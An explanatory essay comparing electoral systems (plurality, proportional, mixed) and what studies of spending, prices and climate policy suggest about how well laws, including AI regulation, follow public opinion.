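# Do electoral systems affect how well AI policy reflects public preferences?

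## How votes become policy: the ideas needed to compare countries

Surveys in many democracies find that large majorities favour regulating artificial intelligence (AI), yet their laws differ widely. The European Union has a broad AI Act that applies in all its member states, while the United States Congress has passed nothing comparable. One possible reason is the electoral system, the set of rules by which a country turns votes into seats in its legislature. Two competing explanations are that few people may have AI in mind when they vote and that AI companies may lobby much harder than the public does.

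Golder and Ferland's *Electoral Systems and Citizen-Elite Ideological Congruence* (2018) describes representation as a chain in which citizens' preferences become votes, votes become seats, seats become a government, and the government's proposals become policy. An electoral system acts most directly where votes become seats. It also affects later steps, because the division of seats limits who can govern, and earlier ones, because voters and politicians who can anticipate how votes will be counted adjust their behavior long before election day.

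### From votes to seats

*Electoral System Design* (2005), an overview by the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, groups most of the world's electoral systems into three families. A *majoritarian system* gives each district's seat to its leading candidate. The most common version is *plurality voting*, also called first past the post, in which the candidate with the most votes wins even if most people voted for someone else. Under *proportional representation*, parties win seats roughly in proportion to their votes, either in districts with several members each or in one national district. A *mixed system* fills some seats by district and others from party lists.

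Suppose that four parties compete for 100 seats, and that the national vote splits 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent between Party A, Party B, Party C and Party D. Under proportional representation with a single national district, the seats split the same way. Under plurality voting the national figures settle very little, because the result depends on where each party's voters live. Here is one possible map, with 100 districts of equal size:

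| Districts | Party A | Party B | Party C | Party D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 districts | 46% | 26% | 18% | 10% | A |
| 30 districts | 33% | 41% | 16% | 10% | B |
| 10 districts | 25% | 21% | 44% | 10% | C |
| Whole country | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | |

Party A takes 60 seats with 40 per cent of the vote. Party D wins 10 per cent of the vote in every district but no seats. If every district had split 40-30-20-10, Party A would have won all 100 seats.

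In a mixed system, the parties' seat totals depend heavily on whether the list seats make up for the district results. If a country has 50 list seats and 50 districts, with the three kinds of district in the same proportions as before, the districts elect 30 members for Party A, 15 for Party B and 5 for Party C. A *parallel* system shares out the list seats in proportion to the parties' votes and adds them to the district seats. A *compensatory* system, which International IDEA calls mixed member proportional, uses the list seats to bring each party up to its share of the national vote.

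| System | Party A | Party B | Party C | Party D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality voting | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Mixed, parallel | 50 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Mixed, compensatory | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Proportional representation | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

The same votes produce different governments under the three systems. Under plurality voting, Party A governs alone. Under proportional representation, it needs Party B or Party C as a partner, and the other three parties could also govern without it. Under the parallel system, it is one seat short of a majority, so the small Party D can supply the missing seat and demand concessions in return.

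Now suppose that Party A opposes a binding AI safety law and the other three parties want one. Under plurality voting the law must wait for another election, although 60 per cent of voters chose parties that support it. Under proportional representation every possible majority contains at least one party that wants the law. With different party positions, however, plurality voting can serve the majority better. If Party A and Party C want the law and Party B does not, 60 per cent of voters have again chosen parties that support it. A single-party government of Party A can then pass the law at once, whereas a coalition of Party A and Party B may never agree on it.

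Real proportional systems have thresholds, the minimum support a party needs to win a seat. Small districts create a threshold even where the law sets none. International IDEA estimates that a candidate with less than about 10 per cent of the vote is unlikely to win in a four-seat district, so Party D might not win any seats.

Parties and voters also adapt. Some of Party D's supporters, knowing that plurality voting wastes their votes, will move to a larger party they like less. *Representation in Context*, Powell's 2013 presidential address to the American Political Science Association, traces this reasoning to Maurice Duverger, whose "law" links plurality voting with two-party systems. In line with this pattern, more parties entered New Zealand's parliament after it adopted proportional representation, and coalitions followed. But the law has exceptions, such as Malta, which *Patterns of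 Democracy* (Lijphart 2012), a comparison of thirty-six democracies, notes has kept two parties under proportional rules. India has many parties under plurality voting, which Lijphart attributes to its ethnic and religious diversity. A voting rule therefore makes some kinds of government more likely but does not guarantee them.

### Two meanings of "reflecting public preferences"

*Congruence* is the degree to which the policy in force matches what most people want at a given moment. *Responsiveness* is the degree to which policy moves when public opinion moves. The two are easy to confuse, and Matsusaka (2025), in *“Congruence” and “Responsiveness” in the Study of Representation*, sets out the difference in symbols. Let Y stand for the policy and Y* for the policy that citizens prefer. Congruence is greatest when Y equals Y* and falls as the distance between them grows. Responsiveness is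 the coefficient β in the equation

Y = α + βY* + e

where α is a constant and e collects every other influence on policy. If β is 0, policy takes no account of opinion. If β is 1, a change in opinion brings an equal change in policy. Nothing in the equation requires Y and Y* to be close.

Matsusaka illustrates the point with two places that both have a minimum wage of $11 an hour. In the first, citizens used to want $10 and now want $11, and the government does nothing. Its policy is now exactly what people want, even though it did not respond to the change in opinion at all. In the second, citizens used to want $8 and now want $9, and the government raises the minimum to $12. It has fully matched the change in opinion, but its policy is still $3 above what people want.

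Policy can move closer to public opinion even when the two move in opposite directions. On a 0-to-10 scale of strictness for AI rules, if the public's preferred level falls from 9 to 7 while the government tightens the law from 3 to 5, the gap shrinks from 6 points to 2.

The distinction between responsiveness and congruence affects what an opinion poll can show. Many surveys ask whether government should do more, less or the same. Golder and Ferland observe that the answers are more relevant to responsiveness than to congruence, since they show which way people want policy to move but not how far. A finding that most people want more regulation of AI therefore can't show whether a particular statute has gone far enough. A question about a specific measure, such as compulsory safety testing before a company releases a model, gives a better test because the law either includes that measure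 or doesn't. Even then, the comparison covers only one clause of a bill that may have a hundred.

### Why a majority may not get its way

*Salience* is the weight voters give an issue compared with others, especially when deciding how to vote. Many people dislike changing the clocks twice a year, but hardly anyone has chosen a government for that reason. Because of salience, a candidate can lose votes by siding with the majority. For example, 70 of 100 voters might favour a rule and 30 oppose it. If only one of the 70 would switch votes over it, but four of the 30 would, a candidate who sides with the majority loses a net three votes.

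People often feel more strongly about an issue when they have more at stake. A *diffuse interest* is a concern shared by many people who each have too little at stake to organise for it. An *organised interest* is a firm, trade body, union or campaign group with the money, staff and motive to press its case. Suppose a city caps the number of taxi licences, and the cap costs each of 100,000 passengers £10 a year. No passenger will give up an evening to fight over £10. If that £1 million goes to 200 licence holders, each gains £5,000 a year, which is enough reason to hire a lawyer and attend every council meeting.

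If the licensing board then refuses new applicants year after year at the licence holders' urging, this is *capture*, in which a regulated industry shapes the rules to its own advantage against the wider public's wishes. The scholars Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, whose definition appears in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, ask for evidence of a repeated pattern and proof that the industry intended it and acted to bring it about. One lost vote after lobbying would not qualify. They also treat capture as a matter of degree, so an industry may shape only part of a regulator's work.

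Their test needs a measure of the public interest. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter proposes looking to the statutes a legislature has enacted. That works for an established agency with a written mandate, but less well for AI, because in many places the dispute is over whether to have a statute at all. In those places, an observer has to rely on what the public says it wants.

The last obstacle is the *veto point*, any body or stage that can stop a proposed law, such as a second chamber, a president or a coalition partner. Some veto points are set by a constitution, while others arise from politics. The textbook chapter *Veto Players* explains that a party typically gains the power to block policy changes when it joins a coalition. Because veto points make existing rules harder to change, each additional one helps people who want no AI law in a country that has none, but makes a strict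 law harder to repeal in a country that has one.

### Two rival expectations

There are theoretical reasons to expect better representation from either kind of voting rule. The case for proportional representation draws on Lijphart's distinction between majoritarian democracy, where the wishes of "the majority of the people" should prevail when people disagree, and consensus democracy, where the wishes of "as many people as possible" should count. Proportional rules fit the second view because a party with a tenth of the vote has members who can question ministers, draft bills and perhaps make AI rules a condition of joining a government. Proportional rules should also keep policy near the middle. If legislators were lined up from left to right, the party in the middle position would be hard to leave out of any majority, and it is likely to be close to the *median voter*, the citizen with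 as many people on one side as on the other.

The argument for majoritarian systems is that two large parties competing for the same undecided voters will both move towards those voters' views. The winner then governs alone, can legislate quickly and has no partner to blame if it breaks a promise. Golder and Ferland add that small shifts in votes can move many seats, which gives governments a strong reason to watch public opinion. In the four-party example, if five voters in every hundred moved from Party B to Party A across the country, Party A would rise from 60 seats to 90 under plurality voting, but only from 40 to 45 under proportional representation.

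The effect depends on close districts, however. If the same five voters in every hundred moved from Party A to Party B instead, Party A would lose no seats under plurality voting, because its lead in its 60 districts is too large. Protect Democracy's *Can proportional representation create better governance?* (2024), a paper from a US group that favours proportional representation, makes this objection about the United States, where partisan map-drawing and the sorting of voters by place have made many districts safe. Powell adds that the effect also depends on the main parties' positions. When they are far apart and refuse to move towards the centre, a single-party majority ends up far from the median voter. This is less of a problem for coalitions, which usually still include the party in the middle.

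Golder and Ferland distinguish a government's willingness to respond to public opinion from its ability to do so, and coalitions may fall short on both. Each party answers first to its own supporters, voters cannot easily tell which partner blocked a measure, and any partner can block one. A proportional system might still bring policy closer to the public when a government forms, while a majoritarian one might respond faster when opinion later shifts. Studies of past decades disagree about how far either expectation holds.

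Both arguments are weaker for AI if voters care little about it. Undecided voters who choose on prices and hospitals give a single-party government no reason to act on AI, however closely it watches them. A coalition party whose supporters feel the same way will trade AI rules for something they care about more. The argument about the middle party also assumes that parties can be placed on a single line, a problem Powell notes with median-voter reasoning generally. A party in the centre on taxes may hold an unusual view on AI, or no view.

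### What else stands between votes and law

The voting rule is also only one of several institutions that shape a law. Lijphart finds that democratic institutions vary along two separate dimensions. The first includes electoral systems, the number of parties, and whether cabinets are coalitions or single-party. The second includes federalism, second chambers, rigid constitutions and courts that can strike down statutes. A country can therefore concentrate power on one dimension and disperse it on the other. The United States elects its House of Representatives mostly by plurality voting, which ought to make passing laws easy, but federal bills also need the agreement of the Senate and normally the president, and the fifty states make their own laws. The United Kingdom also uses plurality voting, and its government can usually carry its bills through Parliament.

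International IDEA warns that a separately elected president without substantial support in the legislature will find it hard to govern, which is a greater risk where proportional rules produce many parties. Federalism may give the public a second way to get the law it wants, through a state or province, but it also makes it harder for voters to tell which government to blame.

European Union membership is the biggest obstacle to a simple comparison of countries. France elects its National Assembly by a two-round majoritarian rule and the Netherlands elects its lower house by proportional representation, yet the same AI Act binds both. Lijphart considers the Union's institutions close to the consensus model, if one treats the Union as a federal state, so French voters live under AI rules made by a power-sharing system. Britain differs from the Netherlands both in its electoral system and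 in being outside the Union, so either could explain a difference between their AI laws.

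## What studies of other policies found: Britain, the Netherlands and 31 European countries

AI laws are too new and too few for a statistical comparison of voting systems, but political scientists have long made that comparison on other questions. Some have measured how far governments stand from their citizens on a left-right scale, some have traced how public spending changes after opinion changes, and some have checked whether particular laws match what most people want. Their findings differ, partly because they measured different things.

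### Left and right

Studies of how close governments are to citizens on the left-right scale use surveys that ask people to place themselves on it, usually from 0 (left) to 10 (right). Researchers then place the government on the same scale, often by averaging the positions of the parties in cabinet, weighted by each party's share of the ministries. If a party at 7 holds two thirds of the ministries and a party at 4 holds the rest, the government is at 6. If the median citizen is at 5, the distance is 1.

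In a book published in 2000, Powell found that governments tended to be closer to their citizens under proportional representation. Wlezien and Soroka (2012) review the research that followed in *Political Institutions and the Opinion–Policy Link*. André Blais and Marc André Bodet argued in 2006 that proportional rules lead to coalitions, which draw governments towards the centre, but also let in more parties, some of them far from the centre. They found little difference between the systems. Matt Golder and Jacek Stramski reached much the same result in *Ideological congruence and electoral institutions* (2010), using surveys taken after national elections in many countries. Legislatures resembled their voters more closely in proportional countries, but governments, which include only some of the parties in the legislature, were not substantively closer to the public.

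Golder and Lloyd (2013), in *Re-evaluating the relationship between electoral rules and ideological congruence*, re-examined Powell's attempt to settle the dispute in favour of proportional systems. Rasmussen, Reher and Toshkov (2018), in *The opinion-policy nexus in Europe and the role of political institutions*, count that article among the works behind the now widespread agreement that, under certain conditions, both systems produce governments that represent citizens about equally well. Powell accepted in the 2013 address that the proportional advantage "has ceased to hold", and suggested it depends on how far apart the parties stand.

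That distance depends on more than the voting rule. Wlezien and Soroka (2015), in *Electoral Systems and Opinion Representation*, found that an index of party polarisation between 1996 and 2006 averaged 2.35 in majoritarian systems and 3.27 in proportional ones, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5 per cent level. They cite the United States as a majoritarian country where other forces have outweighed the pull towards the centre. If polarisation determines which system better reflects public preferences, results from one generation of parties may not hold for the next.

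### The thermostat model

Wlezien and Soroka study what governments do rather than where they stand from left to right, and they use public spending because most rich countries record it every year. They rely on Wlezien's *thermostat model*, in which the public signals for more or less of a policy much as a thermostat signals for more or less heat. In symbols,

R = P* − P

where P is the level of policy in force, P* is the level the public would like, and R is the public's wish for more or less than it has. P and P* play the same part here as Y and Y* in Matsusaka's equation.

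Suppose people want the government to spend 45 per cent of national income and it spends 40. R, the difference, is 5. If the government raises spending to 43 per cent, R falls to 2, although nobody has changed their mind about the right level. If spending then rises to 48 per cent, R becomes −3 and people start asking for cuts. In the other half of the model, the government should respond by raising spending when R is positive and cutting it when R is negative.

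Surveys measure R, the gap between the policy people want and the policy in force, when they ask whether government should do more, less or the same. After a country passes a strict AI law, the share of people answering "more" should fall even if their ideal law stays the same. If the same share answers "more" in a country with a strict law and in a country with none, the public in the first country probably wants stricter regulation.

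Wlezien and Soroka expect the public to react little or not at all to policy on subjects of very low salience, because people can only react to policies they notice. They found that federalism weakens the reaction. In highly centralised countries, a rise in spending of one percentage point of national income was associated with a fall of about 2.3 points in net support for spending, on a scale from −100 to 100. In strongly federal countries, the fall was close to zero. Wlezien and Soroka think this overstates the effect of federalism, because their earlier work found a clear public reaction in the United States and Canada, which are both federal.

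### Spending in 17 countries, then 18

Wlezien and Soroka measured public opinion with data from the International Social Survey Programme, in which people in 17 countries were asked about cutting government spending in up to four waves between 1985 and 2006. Scores range from −100, if everyone strongly favours cuts, to 100, if everyone strongly opposes them. In 1985 the United States scored about −56 and Britain just below zero. They compared these scores with the growth of total government spending a year after each survey. When the score was ten points higher, spending grew about 0.7 percentage points faster, or 0.4 points after they allowed for growth in the economy and in public debt.

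They measured the electoral system by the *effective number of parliamentary parties*, a count that gives large parties more weight than small ones. The usual formula is 1 divided by the sum of the squared seat shares. In the earlier four-party example, the proportional parliament of 40, 30, 20 and 10 seats has an effective number of 3.3, and the plurality parliament of 60, 30 and 10 seats has 2.2.

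On its own, the effective number of parties made no reliable difference to how closely spending followed opinion. It mattered only after Wlezien and Soroka also accounted for *executive dominance*, an index of the cabinet's power over the legislature taken from Lijphart. The table restates their estimates, showing how many percentage points faster spending grows when net support for spending is ten points higher.

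| Effective number of parties | Weak executive | Medium executive | Dominant executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 1.42 | 1.10 | 0.45 |
| 3.3 | 0.83 | 0.50 | −0.14 |
| 3.9 | 0.25 | −0.08 | −0.72 |

In every column, the response gets smaller as the number of parties increases. Wlezien and Soroka conclude that proportional systems respond less to changing opinion between elections, though they may still represent people well through the elections themselves.

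In the table, the United States belongs near the top left, Britain near the top right, and Italy and Israel near the bottom left. No country in the data belongs at the bottom right. The values for the British and Italian positions are 0.45 and 0.25, a small gap next to the American lead over both. Changing the voting rule would probably move a country along both dimensions at once, because plurality voting encourages single-party cabinets, which tend to dominate their parliaments. The American case does not create the pattern, since Wlezien and Soroka found larger and more reliable effects when they left it out.

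They offer two reasons why proportional systems might respond less. One is *coalition friction*, the time and bargaining several parties need to agree on a change. Rasmussen and colleagues give the example of spending cuts that most people want but that no coalition partner will let fall on its own voters. The other is that parties have less incentive to respond, because losing a few votes means losing fewer seats under proportional rules. *The majoritarian and proportional visions and democratic responsiveness* (2015) compared these explanations, and its preliminary results favoured friction. Maedgen and Wlezien (2024), in *Institutional Friction and Policy Responsiveness*, extended the analysis to 18 countries, with up to five surveys in each. They again found less response under proportional rules and traced most of the difference to friction within coalitions. They also found that countries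 with dominant executives respond less than those where power is more evenly balanced between the executive and the legislature. In the United States, for example, Congress can adjust policy when a president goes too far or not far enough.

*Coalition government, legislative institutions, and public policy in parliamentary democracies*, a study of social protection in 15 countries, found that each coalition partner's influence depends on the strength of legislative institutions. Policy should be a compromise among the partners if those institutions can enforce the coalition's bargain, but otherwise the party that holds the ministry should get its way. Where enforcement is weak, a small party in charge of the technology ministry could therefore have influence over AI rules far out of proportion to its number of seats.

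Ferland's *Government Responsiveness under Majoritarian and (within) Proportional Electoral Systems* (2018) examines the same question using social spending, which includes unemployment benefits, in 16 democracies between 1980 and 2016. It compares changes in spending and in the median citizen's left-right position over each government's term. When the median citizen moved one point further from the government, on a scale converted to 0 to 100, majoritarian governments shifted spending towards that citizen by 0.49 per cent of national income. Proportional governments made no detectable change. Among proportional countries, single-party cabinets responded by 0.23 per cent of national income, and cabinets of two or three parties did not respond. Under four-party cabinets, spending moved in the opposite direction to the median citizen. Neither majoritarian nor proportional governments responded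 when the median citizen moved towards them.

This supports the friction account, but some features of the study's design count against proportional systems. Ferland left out governments whose partners changed mid-term, though changing partners is one way a coalition system can respond to new opinion. Proportional governments also changed social spending more on average than majoritarian ones, by 1.66 per cent of national income per term compared with 1.03 per cent, so coalitions were evidently able to change policy, even if the changes did not follow the left-right scale.

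In the newest study, *Intra-government democracy and policy responsiveness to public opinion*, Bohmelt and Ezrow (2026) used data from many countries since the 1970s and found that governments whose parties are more internally democratic respond less to shifts in the median voter's position. Parties that answer to their members may have less freedom to respond to the wider public, whatever the voting rule.

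### Britain and the Netherlands, year by year

McGann, Dellepiane-Avellaneda and Bartle (2022), in *Dynamics of public opinion and policy response under proportional and plurality elections*, studied two countries in detail. They combined national survey questions on tax and spending into one yearly measure of public "mood" for Britain from 1970 to 2015 and for the Netherlands from 1975 to 2015. Because question wording changed over the years, they used a method that examiners use to compare people who sat different tests. They measured policy by non-defence government spending as a share of national income, after removing the automatic effect of unemployment on benefit spending.

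In the Netherlands, a one-year shift in mood to one standard deviation left of average raised spending by a total of 0.96 per cent of national income over the following four years, with the largest effect after three years. Having a Labour prime minister made no statistically significant difference. In Britain, the same shift in mood raised spending by only 0.44 per cent, and the party in power mattered much more. With mood at its average, spending fell by 0.89 per cent of national income a year under the Conservatives and rose by 0.63 per cent a year under Labour. Mood had to be two standard deviations left of average before a Conservative government stopped cutting spending.

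McGann and colleagues call the British pattern "overshooting". Opinion moved right during the 1970s, and voters elected Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives in 1979. As the government cut spending, opinion moved left, but the Conservatives kept winning because many voters doubted that Labour could run the country. By 1990 public opinion was two standard deviations to the left. The reverse happened after Labour won in 1997. Labour raised spending from 2001 while opinion moved right, and won again in 2005 with 35 per cent of the vote.

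Their model of voting helps explain how this could last. A one-standard-deviation shift in mood to the left added about 1.9 points to Labour's lead over the Conservatives. A Conservative gain of about 1.7 points in relative reputation for competence cancelled this out, and a typical swing in that reputation was six points. If British voters put so little weight on tax and spending, which are central to party politics, they seem unlikely to punish a government over AI rules alone.

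Dutch policy changed through bargaining. In 1991 the Dutch Labour Party was governing with the Christian Democrats as public opinion moved right, and the government began to reform sickness and disability pay. Trade unions and many in the Labour Party opposed the reform. But Labour could not stop it by leaving the government, because the Christian Democrats could have formed a majority with the free-market liberals instead. Labour stayed, and in return got union contracts extended to part-time workers. This case counts against the idea that every coalition partner has a veto, since a partner can block a change only if the others cannot replace it.

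McGann and colleagues use these cases to answer Wlezien and Soroka. They reject the argument about friction because parties have to consider which policies will be acceptable in the next coalition as well as the next election. They reject the argument about incentives because it assumes that voters choose the party closest to them on policy, whereas British voters gave more weight to competence. They also object that the international surveys measure opinion at intervals of at least five years, longer than the time between most elections, and so cannot show what happens between elections. In the Netherlands, the largest shifts in opinion and the policy changes that accompanied them, in 1982, 1986 and 1991, all came between elections.

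Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Wlezien and Soroka looked for a change in spending one year after each survey. McGann and colleagues estimate a one-year effect of 0.77 in Britain and a statistically insignificant 0.22 in the Netherlands. Over four years, their estimates are 0.44 for Britain and 0.96 for the Netherlands. The one-year figures are imprecise, and a simpler model with only the one-year effect puts Britain at 0.32. Still, the pattern fits a coalition system that responds later but more fully. Ferland's design would also miss much of such a response, because a change that takes three years will often fall in the next government's term. A three-year delay would matter more for AI policy than for pension reform, because companies release several generations of AI models in that time.

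A comparison of two countries cannot isolate the effect of the voting rule. Dutch governments also consult union and employer federations, which could explain both the delay and the closeness to public opinion. McGann and colleagues reply that the disability reforms passed despite opposition from both groups. They acknowledge that Dutch opinion may have followed the politicians, since all three main parties argued that reform was necessary. The British estimate also depends on the period studied, as mood had no significant effect on spending when they extended the data back to 1948. Finally, governments can adjust spending a little in every budget, while a parliament may vote on a general AI law only once in a decade.

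### Twenty policies in 31 countries

Rasmussen and colleagues compared opinion and law directly on 20 specific questions, from smoking in bars to same-sex marriage. They took opinion from international surveys between 1998 and 2013 and checked whether each country had the policy in force at the time, which gave them 491 combinations of country and policy. They counted a policy as congruent if it was in force and most people with an opinion supported it, or if it was not in force and most opposed it.

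Law matched majority opinion in 63 per cent of cases overall. The figure was 75 per cent in France, 68 in the Netherlands, 55 in Britain and 41 in Italy and Poland. These differences between countries were no greater than chance would produce, but the differences between issues were very large. A comparable study of the American states found a match only about half the time.

| Policy | Average support | Countries where law matched the majority |
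|---|---|---|
| Progressive income tax | 81% | 94% |
| National minimum wage | 69% | 89% |
| Smoking bans in bars and pubs | 68% | 68% |
| Asylum seekers' right to work | 76% | 38% |
| Ban on plastic waste in landfills | 83% | 21% |
| Warnings on alcoholic drinks | 80% | 7% |

Neither large majorities nor a particular voting rule led to warnings on bottles. Across the 20 issues, however, Rasmussen and colleagues found that law was more likely to match opinion on issues with more media coverage, which they measured by the share of *Financial Times* articles on Europe devoted to each issue. This favours salience over institutions as an explanation. Some of the 20 issues, such as abortion, are poor guides to AI. Consumer prices and climate policy may be better guides, because on those issues, as on AI, a large public faces a small group of firms.

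The electoral system made no detectable difference to how often law matched public opinion, and neither did federalism or the power of parliament over the cabinet. Of the institutions studied, only a second legislative chamber made a detectable difference. After adjustment for other factors, law matched opinion in 57 per cent of cases in countries with two chambers and 69 per cent in countries with one.

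Rasmussen and colleagues suggest that opposing mechanisms cancel out. Coalition bargaining makes it harder for proportional governments to act on public opinion, while majoritarian governments have reason to please a few marginal districts rather than the whole country. The data are consistent with this explanation, but they would look much the same if electoral systems had no effect, or if the study had too few cases to detect one.

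As McGann and colleagues point out, only Britain and France had majoritarian elections. Britain had 11 matches out of 20 and France had 15 out of 20, for a combined 65 per cent, compared with about 63 per cent in the other 29 countries. With only 40 majoritarian cases, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, so a real ten-point advantage for either system could easily go undetected.

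Rasmussen and colleagues' main measure, the effective number of parties, varies more across their countries. Their estimate implies that each additional party lowers the chance of a match by about two percentage points, but this effect is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The measure also describes party fragmentation rather than the voting rule. Malta has proportional elections but scores 2.0, lower than Britain's 2.4.

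To test the cancelling explanation fully, researchers would have to separate issues where the public wants change from those where it prefers the status quo. Friction should make policy match public preferences less well on the first group and better on the second. The result for second chambers gives a partial check. Average support for the policy was above half on 13 of the 20 issues, so a second chamber able to block new laws was more likely to frustrate a majority than to protect one. This fits the lower score for countries with two chambers. Even if the effects cancel over 20 issues, they need not cancel on a single issue such as AI.

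### Few countries, and institutions that come together

All these studies are limited by their small number of countries. Wlezien and Soroka's key estimate uses 28 observations from 13 countries to fit eight coefficients. Ferland's evidence on majoritarian governments comes from 15 pairs of elections in five countries. Collecting more years of data helps less than it seems to, because it adds observations of the same few countries but no new electoral systems.

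One remedy is to compare each country only with itself over time, which removes the influence of anything permanent, such as its history or constitution. This shows the effect of the voting rule only where the rule changed, and in Ferland's data only New Zealand's did, when it moved to proportional representation in 1996. Ferland got substantively the same results without New Zealand. It is reassuring that the results don't depend on one country, but this also means that the contrast between systems rests on differences between countries that never switched.

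Those countries also differ in ways that correlate with their electoral systems. Ferland's majoritarian group consists of Britain, France, Australia, Canada and New Zealand before 1996, and all but France share a British parliamentary tradition. The proportional group is almost entirely European. It includes the Nordic countries and Austria, where unions and employers' federations have long helped make policy. Eight of its twelve members belong to the European Union, while France is now the only EU member in the majoritarian group. The United States differs from the mostly parliamentary proportional countries in both its voting rule and its presidential system, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the voting rule.

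The effect of EU membership could easily be mistaken for an effect of proportional representation. Rasmussen and colleagues found no significant effect of membership in their main models, but when they compared each country with itself over time, law matched opinion significantly more often under EU membership. Researchers can adjust for membership only if the data include enough majoritarian countries inside the EU and enough proportional ones outside it.

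Adjusting for the number of parties or the type of cabinet raises a different problem, because the voting rule influences both. A study that compares only countries with the same number of parties excludes one of the main ways proportional representation could affect policy.

The AI Act makes the shortage worse because it covers all 27 EU members, so a statistical study that counted them separately would count one law 27 times.

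## When a large unorganised public faces a small organised one: consumer prices and climate policy

Rules on AI safety would put costs on a few large firms for the benefit of millions of people. Consumer prices and climate policy often involve a similar conflict between one industry and everyone else, and researchers have compared voting systems on both. Much of the research on voting systems instead looks at total public spending, which does not involve this kind of conflict.

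### Why the few tend to beat the many

The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a proposed rule would save ten million consumers £5 each and cost five firms £10 million each. Either side could raise its chance of winning by 20 percentage points with a £1 million campaign. With £50 million at stake, the campaign is worth £10 million to each side as a whole.

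One firm can pay for the whole campaign and still profit, because a 20-point better chance of keeping £10 million is worth £2 million. A consumer who gives £10 improves the chance of winning by two in a million, which is worth a thousandth of a penny to them. Anyone who gives nothing still gets the £5 if the campaign succeeds. Olson called this the free-rider problem. If all ten million consumers reason this way, nobody pays and the campaign never starts, although each would gain from it.

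Some political scientists had argued that politicians must respect even unorganised people, because those people would organise if politicians seriously harmed their interests. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) points out that, by Olson's reasoning, this threat is weak, because officials can ignore a group they know is unlikely to form.

Olson allowed for exceptions. An organisation can offer benefits only to its members, as the AARP, an American association for older people, does with discounts. It can compel people to pay, as some unions have done, or lobby as a sideline to another service. Elections can also help large groups, since voting takes little effort and each person has one vote regardless of wealth. But a group gains from its size only if enough of its members base their vote on the issue.

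### Quiet politics

*Quiet politics and business power* (Culpepper 2011) compares how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regulate hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. Takeovers can put many people out of work, but the public rarely follows the rules that govern them. Parties and legislatures mostly stayed out of the issue, and organised managers shaped the rules to suit themselves. Culpepper attributes their success to lobbying capacity and the deference of legislators, and much less to campaign donations. *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, a later article on the theory, explains that governments also depend on business for technical expertise.

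A Dutch committee on corporate governance illustrates the method. *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of Culpepper's book, recounts his argument that the committee served corporate leaders well, even though it might look like a failure, because they used it to shape the agenda and protect their freedom of action.

Organised business has less of an advantage when an issue becomes prominent, as accounting firms' conflicts of interest did. Culpepper writes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", and his example of high-salience, or "noisy", politics is executive pay. Takeovers drew less public attention, and managers had the upper hand on them in majoritarian France and in Germany and the Netherlands, which have proportional systems. The voting rule may therefore make little difference on issues that few voters notice.

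Low salience can also help civil servants. Simstich (2025) notes in *Policy Design Below the Political Radar* that those with specialist knowledge are most powerful when the public is paying little attention, and can use that knowledge to resist business. Whether industry wins a low-salience dispute may depend on whether the ministry has its own experts.

### Prices: a case for majoritarian rules

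Nearly everyone notices prices, so elections could protect consumers even though they are unorganised. In 2002 Ronald Rogowski and Mark Kayser argued that majoritarian elections do this better than proportional ones. They adapted a model of regulation in which consumers can offer politicians only votes, while producers can offer votes and money. Politicians who let an industry charge more please its producers but lose support among consumers.

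Suppose a higher price would bring a party £2 million in donations but lose it 1 per cent of the vote. Under proportional rules it would lose about 1 per cent of the seats. Under plurality voting with many close districts it might lose 3 per cent for the same donations.

The argument holds only if politicians value money for more than the votes it buys. If a party spent every pound on winning votes, those votes would also bring in more seats under plurality voting, and the difference between the systems would disappear.

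Rogowski and Kayser tested the idea on rich democracies using data from 1990. *Electoral Systems and Real Prices* (Chang, Kayser and Rogowski 2008) reports that they found real prices about 10 per cent lower, all else equal, in countries with single-member districts than in those with proportional representation. Chang, Kayser and colleagues (2010) described that test as only a plausibility check, since it covered a single year. Their book extended the analysis to 1970–2000 and to developing countries, and again found lower prices under single-member districts. Chang and colleagues also found that Italian prices fell after Italy moved towards majoritarian rules in the 1990s. But the lira had lost much of its value in 1992, and a fall in a country's currency lowers its prices relative to other countries' whatever its voting system.

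A country's price level is an indirect measure of producers' influence, because it also reflects consumption taxes and much else. Weinberg (2012), in *Do Majoritarian Electoral Systems Favor Consumers*, made a similar criticism and examined agricultural policy directly. Weinberg's results largely agreed with the earlier ones.

Research on trade protection is less favourable to the theory. Tariffs and subsidies help producers at the expense of consumers or taxpayers, so under the theory they should be lower in majoritarian systems. Rickard (2012), in *A Non-Tariff Protectionist Bias in Majoritarian Politics*, found the opposite for subsidies in 68 countries between 1990 and 2006. The share of the budget spent on subsidies was about 2.5 percentage points higher in countries that used plurality voting for at least one legislative chamber. The gap was 1.7 points when Rickard counted only countries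 that filled most lower-house seats that way. It remained when Rickard excluded EU members, which are subject to EU limits on subsidies.

Both findings could hold if majoritarian governments keep shop prices low and pay favoured producers out of general taxation, which consumers are less likely to notice. This would not explain why average tariffs, which raise prices directly, were higher under majoritarian rules in a study by Carolyn Evans of 147 countries from 1981 to 2004, cited by Rickard.

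Geography may account for some of the disagreement. *Electoral Systems, Voters' Interests and Geographic Dispersion* (Rickard 2012) examined subsidies in 14 developed countries. Under plurality voting, people with a shared narrow interest had more influence if they lived close together, because they could decide the result in particular districts. If they were spread across the country, they had more influence under proportional rules, which let them combine their votes.

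### Climate policy: a case for proportional rules

Fuel taxes raise prices now in return for a safer climate later. In the working paper *Institutions, climate change, and the foundations of long-term policymaking* (2019; revised version published in a journal in 2022), Finnegan asks why some democracies have imposed such costs more readily than others. To do so, governments have to survive the anger of voters who pay more and overcome the resistance of industries that stand to lose.

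Finnegan argues that proportional rules help governments withstand voters' opposition, partly through Rogowski and Kayser's mechanism. If small losses of votes lose a party few seats, a government has more freedom both to let an industry overcharge and to tax carbon. A governing party may also stay in office through a new coalition and share the blame with its partners.

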